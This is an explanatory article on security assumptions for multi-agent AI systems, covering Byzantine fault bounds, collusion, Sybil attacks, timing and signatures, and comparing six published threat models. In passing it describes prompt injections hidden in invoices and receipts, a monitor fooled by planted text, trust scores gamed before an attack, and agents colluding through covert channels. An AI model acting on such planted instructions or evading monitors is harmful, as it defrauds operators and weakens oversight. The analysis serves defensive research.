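# Assumptions about attackers, collusion and network timing in security threat models for multi-agent AI systems

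## Threat models, assumptions and guarantees

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or by changing an environment they share. An agent is a program, usually one that runs on a language model, that takes actions and exchanges messages to reach a goal. It may query a database, send an email or order a payment without a person approving each step. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, identifies multi-agent systems by how their agents interact, not by how many language models they run on, so seven agents that run on the same model can still count as seven participants.

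Securing each agent separately does not secure the group. An attacker's text may pass through several well-behaved agents before it reaches one that can spend money. Yang and colleagues also cite work in which truthful reports steered a group towards a false belief.

Anyone who calls such a system secure therefore has to specify what it is secure against. This specification is called a threat model, and it covers what the defender wants to protect, who may attack it, and what the attacker can and cannot do. In *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, the attacker wants to derail the agents' work or trigger harmful actions. The attacker knows each agent's role and tools but not the model's internal parameters, and can plant text for the agents to read, give some of them hostile instructions, or add malicious tools to their toolkits. An attacker who also had the model's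 parameters would fall outside this threat model, so good results on the benchmark would be weak evidence about how a system fares against such an attacker.

A guarantee is a claim that, if the assumptions hold, a particular bad outcome cannot happen, or happens with at most a stated probability. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which describes a system for limiting what agents may do, states its assumptions unusually explicitly. The attacker may control documents, tool outputs and messages between agents, and the system does not rely on the language model to detect the deception. It is meant to restrict a compromised agent to the permissions in a valid "capability", roughly a signed permit. This depends on the attacker being unable to forge signatures or bypass the interface that checks every tool call, and on a person having written the right policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026)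 similarly excludes unsafe actions that the policy permits from its guarantee. For example, if a company's policy lets any agent pay any invoice below $5,000, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who sends a hundred false invoices for $4,900 each.

Those conditions are stated explicitly, but many others are not. A standing assumption is a condition that a threat model takes for granted, often implicitly, and that its guarantee depends on.

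### Seven agents and a payment

Suppose a company uses seven agents to approve payments. When an invoice comes in, each agent examines it, exchanges messages with the others over a network, and decides on "approve" or "refuse". An attacker may control up to two of the agents, and the others do not know which. All seven are supposed to follow a protocol, a set of rules on who sends what to whom and when an agent may decide. The company wants a protocol under which the attacker cannot make the remaining agents reach different decisions or prevent them from deciding.

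This description does not specify whether agents can sign their messages, whether all seven run on the same model, or how long a message may take, and these details matter a great deal.

The company wants two kinds of guarantee, which Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called safety and liveness. A safety property means that something will not happen, and a liveness property means that something must happen. For the payment protocol, safety means that honest agents never make a wrong decision and, in particular, that no two of them decide differently. Liveness means that they eventually decide. As Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later showed that every correctness property, in the formal sense, combines a safety property with a liveness property.

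Safety (honest agents never make conflicting decisions) and liveness (they eventually decide) are each easy to guarantee alone. Agents that never decide cannot disagree, and agents that decide immediately without consulting anyone cannot get stuck. A log can show that safety failed by recording that one honest agent approved what another had refused, but no finite log can prove that liveness failed, because the decision might still come later.

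"Safety" in this technical sense differs from "AI safety", the field concerned with harm from AI systems. If all five honest agents approve a fraudulent invoice, they have still kept the rule that they must never disagree. To exclude that outcome, a designer has to add a ban on approving fraudulent invoices to the safety property, which requires defining a fraudulent invoice.

### Honest agents, Byzantine agents and the fault bound

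An honest agent is one that follows the protocol. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way at all, including in concert with other Byzantine agents. The word comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who imagined generals camped around an enemy city, able to communicate only by messenger, some of them traitors. The loyal generals do what the algorithm prescribes and the traitors do anything they wish. (The generals were originally Albanian, until Lamport took a colleague's advice to find a name less likely to offend.)

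Traitors are hard to handle because they can equivocate, which means sending different messages to different recipients when all should get the same one. In the payment example, a Byzantine agent might report "approve" to three of its colleagues and "refuse" to the other three. Milder faults include crash faults, in which a participant stops for good, and omission faults, in which some of its messages go missing (Abraham, 2019, *The power of the adversary*). A Byzantine agent can imitate both, so a defence against Byzantine agents covers them too.

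Under this definition, an agent that runs on a language model can be Byzantine without being malicious. If a sentence hidden in the invoice persuades an ordinary agent to ignore the protocol, that agent counts as Byzantine for the purposes of the guarantee.

An honest agent can still be wrong. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, although people kept telling them that it had never existed. Every one of those agents may have been following its instructions as well as it could. Lamport and colleagues faced a similar difficulty.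 They wanted to ensure that a small number of traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but found that this would require defining a bad plan precisely, which they did not try to do.

The fault bound, f, is the largest number of Byzantine agents, out of n, that a defence is built to withstand. In the payment example, f is 2 and n is 7, the smallest group that satisfies the classic requirement of 3f + 1 agents. Some bound of this kind is unavoidable. *The threshold adversary* (2019), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, starts by observing that little can be done against an adversary with unlimited power. But the bound is an assumption that the protocol does not enforce, and if three agents are Byzantine, the guarantee does not apply.

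### Three families of assumption

The first group of assumptions, which includes the fault bound, limits the attacker's resources. These assumptions exclude an attacker with more agents, identities, attempts, knowledge or computing power than the defence allows for.

Agents and identities are different resources, because counting agents requires a reliable list of who they are. Yang and colleagues point out that the share of malicious members can change if agents can join or create other agents during a run. A claim such as "secure if fewer than a third are malicious" is therefore incomplete unless it defines who counts as a member. Bitcoin avoids counting members. According to Decentralized Thoughts, its designers assumed that honest participants control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers, however many identities the attackers use.

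The number of attempts an attacker gets matters whenever a guarantee is probabilistic. If a hostile message fools an agent one time in a hundred, and the tries are independent, an attacker with a hundred tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Knowledge matters because an adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to avoid messages that it already blocks. Abraham uses "adaptive" in a narrower sense from distributed computing, for an adversary who chooses which participants to corrupt while the protocol is running. Computing power matters mainly when a protocol uses cryptography. For example, a protocol that relies on signatures assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power to forge them.

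Assumptions about collusion rule out agents working together in ways that the system's designer did not permit. In the payment example, the fault bound already allows the two Byzantine agents to conspire. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that security analysts typically treat all compromised machines as controlled by one very powerful adversary. Collusion becomes a problem when it involves any of the other five agents. If a third agent joins the two and departs from the protocol, it is also Byzantine by definition, so the assumed count of two is wrong.

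The assumption that at most two of the seven agents are faulty is most believable when agents fail independently. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) assumes independent failures among its computers and lists what this requires under attack: each machine should run different software and have its own root password and administrator. Seven agents running on one language model fall far short of these conditions. A sentence that misleads one of them may well mislead all seven, producing as many faulty agents as if they had colluded, even though they never communicated.

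Agents can collude without breaking the protocol. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the example of two sellers' agents that raise prices in step by watching each other, without exchanging messages or being told to collude. Agents that approve invoices might likewise coordinate on which ones to approve while obeying every rule about messages, so a count of rule-breakers would not include them. They could do this over a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as the choice of words in a routine comment. Separating agents is not a sufficient safeguard either, since in several incidents in 2026 agents worked together even though their operators had meant to isolate them.

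Assumptions about network timing exclude messages that arrive later than the protocol can tolerate. These assumptions belong in a threat model because an attacker may cause the delay. In the standard theory, as described in Decentralized Thoughts (2019), an adversary chooses the delay of every message within the model's limits. A synchronous network has a known maximum delay, a partially synchronous network has a maximum that is unknown or holds only eventually, and an asynchronous network has no maximum.

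Timing assumptions are also especially easy to overlook. Lamport and colleagues listed three conditions for their basic solution: every message arrives correctly, the receiver knows who sent it, and the receiver can detect the absence of a message. The first two prevent a traitor from interfering with communication between two other generals. The third deals with a traitor who stays silent, but it also implies a limit on delay, because a general can only call a message absent if it should have arrived by a certain time. Castro and Liskov described how an attacker could exploit such a limit in earlier systems by slowing down honest machines until the others took them for faulty and expelled them. This is generally easier than gaining control of a machine.

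### When an assumption no longer holds

A guarantee can sometimes survive a relaxed assumption if the system has more resources. Suppose the company had assumed that a faulty agent can only crash, and now accepts that it may be Byzantine. Abraham discusses protocols that need n > 3f + 2k agents to withstand f Byzantine faults and k crashes. Under this formula, five agents are enough to withstand two crashes, but withstanding two Byzantine faults takes seven, so the company can keep its guarantee by adding two agents.

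In other cases, a weaker guarantee remains. Castro and Liskov's protocol needs no timing assumption for safety, but for liveness it needs the mild assumption that delays do not grow too fast indefinitely. Without that assumption, the seven agents may never decide about the invoice, but no two honest agents will give different answers. Most companies would probably prefer an unpaid invoice to one that half of their agents regard as paid. Designers also deliberately accept a weaker guarantee in order to tolerate more attackers. According to *Crash Omission Byzantine* (2021), from Decentralized Thoughts, protocols can withstand any number of Byzantine participants short of all of them if the honest ones need only agree among themselves and need not be able to prove their decision. One such protocol, by Dolev and Strong, works in a synchronous network, but it would be of limited use to a company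 whose bank asks for proof.

A system can also lose its guarantee entirely if one attacker can register as several agents. Suppose the seven places are open to any agent that registers, and one attacker registers five times. The agents still count seven participants and assume that at most two are Byzantine, but a single party now holds five votes. This is called a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that, without a logically centralized authority, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. Adding places does not help if the attacker can fill those as well. Douceur discusses, as one remedy, a trusted agency that certifies identities, but the guarantee then depends on nobody deceiving the agency.

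## What published threat models for agent systems assume

Most defences for language-model agents depend on a trusted component, like the agency in Douceur's remedy, and on assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Researchers usually state these assumptions in a section headed "Threat model". Comparing several such sections on the same points shows which assumptions are common and which authors tend to leave out.

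### Six threat models compared

Of six papers from 2025 and 2026, one, *TAMAS*, is a benchmark that tests attacks on teams of four agents, and the other five propose defences. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that records the agents' messages and tool calls as a graph, looks for anomalies and can intervene. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each agent in a debate its own detector instead of using a central monitor. Each detector ranks the other agents by the credibility of their messages and cuts off the lowest-ranked. *SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) selects a few agents from a pool of twenty for each query, favouring those with high trust scores.

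*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a single false claim spreads through a team of agents and puts a filter between them to stop it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, in which a group of workers answers a question and a group of evaluators scores the answers. The evaluators combine their scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted scores, so a few extreme scores cannot move the result far.

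"Not mentioned" means that a paper's threat-model section does not address the point, although the paper may do so elsewhere.

| Threat model | Attacker's knowledge | Compromised agents | Collusion | Forged identities | Tampering with messages | Network timing | Trusted component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TAMAS* | Roles and tools, not model parameters | One or more, no upper limit | Allowed | Not mentioned for agents | Indirect, through planted text and compromised agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
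| He and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Listed as a risk, not as something the attacker can arrange | Not mentioned | Indirect, through shared memory and crafted messages | Not mentioned | Monitor and execution infrastructure |
| Feng and Pan | Not mentioned | One or more, no upper limit | Implied, since malicious agents share one objective | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Defender's full access to transcripts |
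| Xie and colleagues | Agent graph and past messages, not model weights | No count; a false claim enters at a chosen agent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Can inject messages | Not mentioned | Hidden instructions, host machine and training process |
| Jamshidi | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed, through corrupted intermediate outputs | Not mentioned | Trust scores and selection procedure |
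| Jo | Not mentioned | A minority of each group | Allowed among Byzantine agents | Excluded by signatures | Excluded by signatures, but equivocation allowed | Synchronous, with a known maximum delay | Cryptography and users |

Only one of the six threat models, Jo's, states an assumption about network timing. The other five were published without mentioning it. This sample is too small to estimate how common such assumptions are across the field, and a much larger survey by Yang and colleagues lists synchrony among the conditions that some defences depend on.

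### Trusted monitors and other protected components

He and colleagues assume that the attacker has not compromised the monitor or the infrastructure that the agents run on. The monitor has "privileged access" to the record of the agents' actions and to the system's state. Their assumption excludes what Yang and colleagues call an infrastructure adversary, an attacker who controls a shared component such as the coordinator, the message router or the defence itself.

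Researchers have good practical reasons to assume that the monitor is trusted. A guarantee has to start from something trusted, and one monitor with a narrow task is probably easier to protect than seven agents that open invoices from strangers. The assumption also lets researchers measure how well a monitor detects attacks without also having to defend it.

SentinelAgent's monitor runs on a language model and reads text that the attacker can influence. The paper gives attackers full control over the prompts and messages that users submit. Suppose an attacker hides a line in an invoice telling any auditing software that the finance department has already cleared the payment. The seven agents read that line, and the monitor may read it too. If the monitor believes it, the attacker has compromised the monitor without touching the infrastructure. The threat model excludes this case by assumption,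 so an experiment that stays within it cannot measure how easy the monitor is to fool.

Feng and Pan object to central monitoring because it creates a single point of failure. Their defender can read all transcripts exchanged with the agents but cannot modify or reset an agent's internal reasoning, which is realistic when different organisations own the agents. The defender can therefore silence a malicious agent but not repair it. The defence depends on complete transcripts, so it does not cover agents that communicate in other ways, such as by editing a shared file. A hidden signal inside an ordinary-looking message would appear in the transcript, but the detector might not recognise it.

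In SGTO-MAS, the attacker cannot directly manipulate the trust scores or the procedure that selects agents. An attacker can still earn a high score, though. After each round, Jamshidi updates an agent's trust as follows:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × (compliance − risk penalty)

Here λ sets how slowly trust changes. If λ is 0.9, for example, an agent that starts at 0.5 and behaves perfectly, with a compliance of 1 and no penalty, has a trust of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.94, after 20 rounds. It can then approve one large false invoice, and its opinion carries more weight than that of most newcomers. If the system notices and scores that round as zero, the agent's trust falls only to about 0.85. The assumption rules out editing the scores, but an attacker can still earn a high score by behaving well before it attacks.

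Xie and colleagues make weaker trust assumptions. Their filter treats every new claim as unverified and relies only on claims it has already confirmed and on evidence from designated verification tools. An attacker who controls one of those tools, such as the supplier database that the agents check invoices against, could get a false claim confirmed. The filter therefore depends on the tools being trustworthy, much as *AGENTCAP* depends on its tool-checking interface.

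### What the attacker knows

Xie and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker than *TAMAS* does, one who knows which agents send messages to which others and has seen the messages so far. They add that an attacker who didn't know these connections could infer them from the traffic. Neither attacker knows the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. This excludes attackers who use the weights to compute text that the model is especially likely to obey.

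Secret weights are a plausible assumption for a model that a company offers only as an online service, but not for an open model, which anyone can download. For example, all the worker agents in Jo's experiments ran on open-source models, so a threat model with secret weights would not fit that system.

Xie and colleagues also limit the attacker to the application's ordinary interfaces: user prompts, retrieved documents and injected messages. The attacker cannot change the agents' hidden instructions, run code on the host machine or poison the training data. They want to find out whether normal collaboration amplifies small errors even without a powerful attacker, and they explicitly exclude adaptive attacks.

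When a paper uses the same threat model for an attack and a defence, a restriction like this makes the attack result stronger and the defence result weaker. The attack would presumably work at least as well for an attacker with more power. The defence might not hold up, since a filter may stop attackers who know nothing about it and still fail against one who rephrases a false claim until it gets through.

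### How many agents, and which ones count

Jo is the only one of the six to limit the number of compromised agents. Of N evaluators, fewer than (N − 1)/2, rounded down, can be Byzantine, so seven evaluators can include at most two Byzantine agents and fifteen at most six. The paper calls this an honest majority, but the formula is stricter, because eight honest evaluators out of fifteen are a majority and still don't satisfy it. In Jo's test with exactly that split, a Byzantine worker's answer won.

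A benchmark such as *TAMAS* does not need to assume a limit on the number of malicious agents, because it measures attacks and offers no guarantees. A defence that assumes no limit can still perform well in tests, but it offers no guarantee either. In SentinelNet, the number of agents that each detector cuts off works somewhat like a limit. If a detector drops only the lowest-ranked agent and three are malicious, the other two remain until a later round.

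Papers that state how many agents may be Byzantine do not always mean the same thing by the term. In *TAMAS*, a Byzantine agent is a single compromised agent that produces inconsistent or nonsensical output, and collusion is a separate kind of attack. Jo uses the classical meaning, which includes collusion. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) widens the term to include honest agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers, on the grounds that other agents cannot distinguish a hallucination from an attack.

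The choice of definition affects whether a guarantee applies. Suppose an attacker controls two of the seven payment agents and a third misreads a blurred invoice. Under the classical definition only the first two are Byzantine, so a fault bound of two holds, but the wider definition includes the third agent and the bound is exceeded. Jo instead assumes that honest mistakes stay within a known probability distribution. This is a substantial assumption if the agents share a model, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

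All the threat models that allow collusion assume it occurs among agents the attacker has compromised. In Jo's experiments, for instance, Byzantine evaluators give full marks to Byzantine workers and zero to honest ones. Among other risks, He and colleagues list emergent collusion in which no single agent appears malicious, but they give no limit on how many agents it might involve. Yang and colleagues note that a shared model, prompt or source can make agents agree without any collusion.

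Forged identities receive the least attention. *TAMAS* includes an attack called impersonation, but it only adds a phrase such as "As requested by the admin" to the user's request, and no agent pretends to be another. In DecentLLMs, agents sign their messages, so an attacker without an agent's key cannot impersonate it. Signatures do not prevent a Sybil attack, however. Jo motivates the system by the spread of agents on open blockchain platforms, where such attacks are an obvious concern, yet the threat model assumes that most members of each group are honest. The paper does not specify who may join, which makes this assumption harder to defend.

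### Messages and delays

In most of the six threat models, the attacker influences messages by changing what the agents read or write. An attacker who controls the network can instead alter, drop or delay a message between two agents that are both working properly. Researchers have already tested altering messages this way. In some of the studies that Yang and colleagues survey, attackers intercept and rewrite messages without compromising the models at either end. Feng and Pan use such an attack to train their detectors, although their threat model describes an adversary who compromises agents.

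Among systems whose papers do not mention timing, some may not need a timing assumption, but others probably rely on an unstated one. The debates in SentinelNet, for example, proceed in rounds, and somebody has to decide when a round is over. If one of seven agents has not answered, the others can wait, perhaps forever, or continue without it. Continuing is safe only if honest agents answer in time.

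DecentLLMs assumes a known limit on communication delays between agents, but language models also need time to write their answers, and that time varies by model. Jo therefore recommends a conservative timeout for writing answers. If the timeout is too short, the system discards answers from slow but honest workers, which could leave Byzantine workers in the majority among the rest. An attacker could cause this by slowing down honest agents, as Castro and Liskov described for earlier systems.

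### What surveys and frameworks find missing

According to Yang and colleagues, a complete threat model states where the attacker starts, what the attacker can control, how long the attack persists, and whom and what the defence protects. They examined 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them the set of agents stays fixed, and the other two let agents create new ones only to a limited extent and under a single administrator. Only 18 of the 44 report the exact number of agents. Without that number, readers cannot work out what fraction the attacker controlled or compare it with a fault bound.

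The same audit found that many evaluations do not show whether having several agents affected the attack's success. Twenty-one works studied attacks that could also be tried on a single agent, but only six compared the two settings.

Slow attacks are another gap in published threat models. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the layer of the system under attack and by the time between planting an attack and its effect. For three of the seven layers (coordination between agents, the ecosystem of tools and packages, and governance), attacks that span sessions, lie dormant or build up gradually account for 9 of 144 entries, or 6.3%. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests such attacks on any layer. Chu did the sorting alone and warns that individual counts could be off by one.

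Chu illustrates the problem with a customer-support agent that reads a receipt containing a hidden instruction to approve a certain customer's future refunds. The agent saves the instruction in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The first log shows a routine ticket, and the second shows a routine refund. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker with a limited number of interactions and do not cover a case like this.

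Chu's template for a threat model has four dimensions: the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An author could complete all four without stating the number of compromised agents or any assumption about network timing. Chu does discuss Byzantine agents later in the survey, but incorrectly says that the standard theory assumes a fixed, known number of them. The theory needs only an upper bound, although Chu is right that an infection spreading from agent to agent could exceed that bound during a run.

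Chu also credits "Jo and Park" with proving that language-model agents need new verification methods, which no classical protocol provides. Jo's paper on DecentLLMs, written with Chanik Park, contains no such proof. It presents and tests a protocol that uses established methods for broadcasting messages and combining scores. The paper does not support Chu's claim, though Chu may mean another work by the same pair.

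*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency, scores 16 security and governance frameworks that organisations use against 193 threats in nine categories. In their view, most frameworks assume that software follows a predictable path, keeps no memory between tasks, has clear trust boundaries and receives hostile inputs that a defender can identify. Multi-agent systems often meet none of these conditions.

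Non-determinism, the tendency of agents to behave differently from one run to the next, was the weakest category, with an average score of 1.231 on a three-point scale. Data leakage was next at 1.340. Both were below 2, which Nguyen and colleagues had set as the minimum expected average. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, was the best framework overall, with 65.3% coverage.

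They also report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category, which seems to contradict the 65.3% figure. Both could be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. Then 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, which is just below the minimum for majority coverage and only 48% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. The results also depend on the list of threats. The team used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidates, and a single certified professional did the first expert check.

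One threat on the list exploits delays in human response. Some approval systems carry out an action automatically if nobody responds within a set period. An attacker can submit a payment request on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and the system makes the payment before anyone returns on Monday. Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejecting unanswered requests when the time runs out. This sacrifices some liveness, since a legitimate invoice may go unpaid over the weekend.

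## Theorems on the number of Byzantine agents

Of the six threat models compared above, only Jo's limits the number of compromised agents. In the early 1980s, researchers in distributed computing worked out much of the mathematics of how high such a limit can be. Their theorems don't depend on how an agent is built, so they apply to language-model agents as well as to the aircraft computers that prompted the research.

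The central result is that agreement without signatures requires n ≥ 3f + 1, so more than two thirds of the agents must be honest. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved this in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), after work on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control. SIFT's designers had at first assumed that simple majority voting would be enough. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls a general belief at the time that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty processor.

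### Why three agents cannot withstand one

Suppose the company has only three payment agents, A, B and C. A examines an invoice and reports its verdict to B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. Lamport and colleagues require that honest recipients use the same verdict and that, if A is honest, they use the one A sent. The messages are unsigned, but each agent can tell who sent it a message.

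1. Suppose A is honest and sends "approve" to both. C is Byzantine and tells B that A said "refuse". Because A is honest, B must use "approve".
2. Now suppose A is Byzantine and sends "approve" to B and "refuse" to C. C truthfully tells B that A said "refuse". B has received exactly the same messages as before, so it must again use "approve".
3. C is in the same position with the verdicts swapped. For all C knows, an honest A sent "refuse" to both and a Byzantine B is lying about it, so C must use "refuse".
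4. When A is the Byzantine agent, B therefore uses "approve" and C uses "refuse". Both are honest, and they disagree.

B can tell that one of the other two is lying but not which one, because either could be framing the other (Roughgarden, 2021). More discussion does not help, since the formal proof by Pease and colleagues covers even protocols with infinitely many rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to rely on that proof because they had seen equally plausible informal arguments for false results.

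The impossibility result for three agents, one of them Byzantine, extends to larger groups. Suppose six agents could withstand two Byzantine agents among them. Three computers could then run two agents each, and one Byzantine computer would corrupt only two agents. The three computers would therefore withstand one Byzantine computer, which contradicts the three-agent result. The same argument shows that n agents cannot withstand f Byzantine ones whenever n is at most 3f.

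The bound also holds under weaker requirements. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who need only attack within ten minutes of each other. If three generals could do this, they could solve the original problem by using 1:00 as a code for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤ 1/3 Error is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2021) shows that the bound also applies to randomised protocols that may fail with a constant probability.

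### Why seven agents can withstand two

With four agents, of which one may be Byzantine, two rounds are enough to reach agreement. Each agent sends its verdict to the other three, then relays the verdicts it received. It now has three reports of every other agent's verdict, one direct and two relayed, and uses the majority, or a default if there is none. If the verdict came from an honest agent, at least two of the three reports are correct. If it came from the Byzantine agent, the other three agents all relay faithfully, so they hold the same reports and reach the same result.

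When f = 2 of n = 7 agents are Byzantine, reaching agreement takes three rounds. In the algorithm of Pease and colleagues, an agent can accept a value at once if a group of more than (n + f)/2 agents, here at least five, consistently supports it. Any two groups of five have at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members in common. At most two of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest and has told everyone the same thing. Two honest agents therefore cannot find groups of five that support different values. The five honest agents are also enough to form such a group, so if the Byzantine agents stay silent, they cannot prevent one from forming.

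If up to two of six agents may be Byzantine, no group size guarantees both that honest agents can form a group without the attacker and that any two groups share an honest member. Only four agents are sure to be honest, so a group that can form without the attacker has at most four members. But two groups of four may share only 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 members, and both of those could be Byzantine. In general, if up to f of n agents may be Byzantine, any two groups of n − f agents share at least n − 2f members. This is more than f, which guarantees an honest shared member, exactly when n ≥ 3f + 1.

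This kind of agreement takes many messages. In Lamport and colleagues' version, sending one agent's verdict to the other six takes 6 messages in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third. If all seven agents do this for one invoice, they send 1,092 messages, though they can combine many of them. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) presents a method whose message count grows much more slowly for large groups, but it takes 4f + 4 rounds, or twelve for f = 2.

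### Signatures and what they prove

The three-agent argument works because C can misreport what A said. B knows that the report came from C but cannot check its content. A transferable signature removes this problem. It is a piece of data that only the signer can produce and anyone can check, so an agent can pass on a signed message as evidence. A Byzantine C can then withhold A's "approve" but cannot change it to "refuse". If A signs both verdicts, B and C exchange the messages they received, see that A has contradicted itself, and both use a default such as "refuse".

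Writers use "authenticated" in two senses. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the 3f + 1 theorem for "authenticated" channels, meaning channels on which the receiver knows who sent each message. A Decentralized Thoughts post on signed messages (2019) uses the same word for a system with transferable signatures and a trusted directory of everyone's public keys. A supplier's claim that its agents exchange authenticated messages is therefore not enough to determine which bound applies.

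Some agent systems have neither property. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication, and agents often identify one another by role descriptions and conversational context. If an agent accepts any message that begins "I am the auditor", one attacker can impersonate several other agents, and the system does not meet even the conditions of the 3f + 1 theorem.

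In a synchronous network, signatures let one agent broadcast its verdict reliably no matter how many of the others are Byzantine. The protocol by Dolev and Strong mentioned earlier does this in f + 1 rounds. The sender signs its verdict and sends it to everyone, and each recipient adds its own signature and forwards it. An agent accepts a verdict in round k only if the verdict carries k different signatures, beginning with the sender's. At the end, an agent that has accepted exactly one verdict uses it; otherwise it uses the default.

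Requiring one more signature each round prevents a last-minute attack. Otherwise, a Byzantine sender could wait until the final round and send its verdict to only a few agents, who would have no time to tell the rest. With seven agents and f = 2, a verdict that arrives in round three needs three signatures, so at least one comes from an honest agent, which sent the verdict to everybody when it signed. Decentralized Thoughts notes that Lamport and colleagues had already proposed a very similar protocol but did not explicitly say that agents must reject late messages. They did give deadlines in their section on implementation.

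Dolev and Strong proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, even if agents sign their messages and the faulty agents' only fault is failing to pass messages on.

### Broadcast and consensus

In a broadcast, one agent has a value and the others need to receive the same one. In consensus, every agent starts with its own value, and if all the honest agents start with the same value, they must decide on it. Signatures help less with consensus than with broadcast. According to *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication*, even with signatures and a synchronous network, tolerating f Byzantine agents requires at least n = 2f + 1 agents in total, so the honest agents must be a majority.

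Suppose three of six agents want to approve an invoice and the other three want to refuse it. If the second three are Byzantine, the honest agents all started with "approve" and must decide on it. If the first three are Byzantine, the decision must be "refuse". If all six are honest, they must agree. Byzantine agents can make these cases look identical by behaving like honest agents with a different opinion, so no protocol can guarantee the required outcome in all three. Signatures do not help, because nobody has forged or altered anything.

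A group of seven agents can therefore tolerate three Byzantine members. Each agent broadcasts its signed verdict, every honest agent ends up with the same list of seven verdicts, and the majority verdict wins. If four agents are Byzantine, the three honest agents still get identical lists, but the attacker controls four of the seven votes and can choose the verdict they accept.

This distinction probably explains an apparent contradiction between the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues and Lamport's later note on it. The paper proves that with authenticators, an early form of signature, the agents can agree on a list of everyone's values despite any number of faults. Lamport wrote that 2f + 1 processors are enough with digital signatures, which fits the case where the agents must also decide by majority.

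An honest majority is also necessary if a bank wants proof of the decision, as in the earlier example. Decentralized Thoughts points out that an agent cannot prove to an outsider when it received a message. A bank that was offline during the vote could therefore see a complete set of signatures without knowing whether they arrived in time.

### What limits on computing power provide

A signature is just data, so an attacker could in principle guess it. Lamport and colleagues accept that designers cannot rule this out but can make the probability as small as they like. A simple scheme is enough if the only danger is random malfunction, but if there is an intelligent attacker, breaking the scheme must take far more computing power than the attacker has.

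Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) explains why signatures raise the bound. In the impossibility proof, the attacker runs imaginary copies of the honest agents and uses their messages to deceive the real ones. This requires simulating n + f agents, which is easy on an ordinary computer if there are no signatures. If the honest agents have secret keys and everyone has a reliable directory of the matching public keys, the attacker cannot produce the copies' signatures.

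Proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, achieves something similar without a directory. Participants have to solve computational puzzles, so simulating many participants takes a lot of computing power. If computing power is spread evenly among participants, such systems can tolerate more than a third of them being Byzantine, up to roughly half.

Cryptography does not protect an agent that signs whatever an attacker persuades it to sign. A valid signature shows which key produced it, not whether the agent behind the key followed the protocol. Attackers can also reuse old signatures. If an agent signs the word "approve" for one invoice, an attacker can attach that signed word to another. Lamport and colleagues recommend sequence numbers to prevent this, and a payment system would also need the agent to sign the invoice together with the approval.

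### Networks with missing links

These results assume that every agent can contact every other agent directly. If some links are missing, some agents must relay messages for others, and the network may tolerate fewer Byzantine agents. The limit also depends on the network's connectivity, κ, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect the rest. For a fully connected network, κ is n − 1. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) explains that agreement without signatures requires both n ≥ 3f + 1 and f < κ/2.

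Suppose four agents relay all the messages between two parts of a network, and two of them are Byzantine. An agent on the far side hears from two relays that the verdict was "approve" and from the other two that it was "refuse", and it cannot tell which pair is honest. Adding a fifth, honest relay would give the correct verdict a majority.

With signatures, relays can withhold a message but not change it, so a single honest route is enough. Lamport and colleagues proved that honest agents can then agree on one agent's message as long as they remain connected through one another. The table applies both conditions to broadcasts in a synchronous network of seven agents and gives the largest number of Byzantine agents that the network can withstand wherever the attacker places them.

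| Network of seven agents | Connectivity | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
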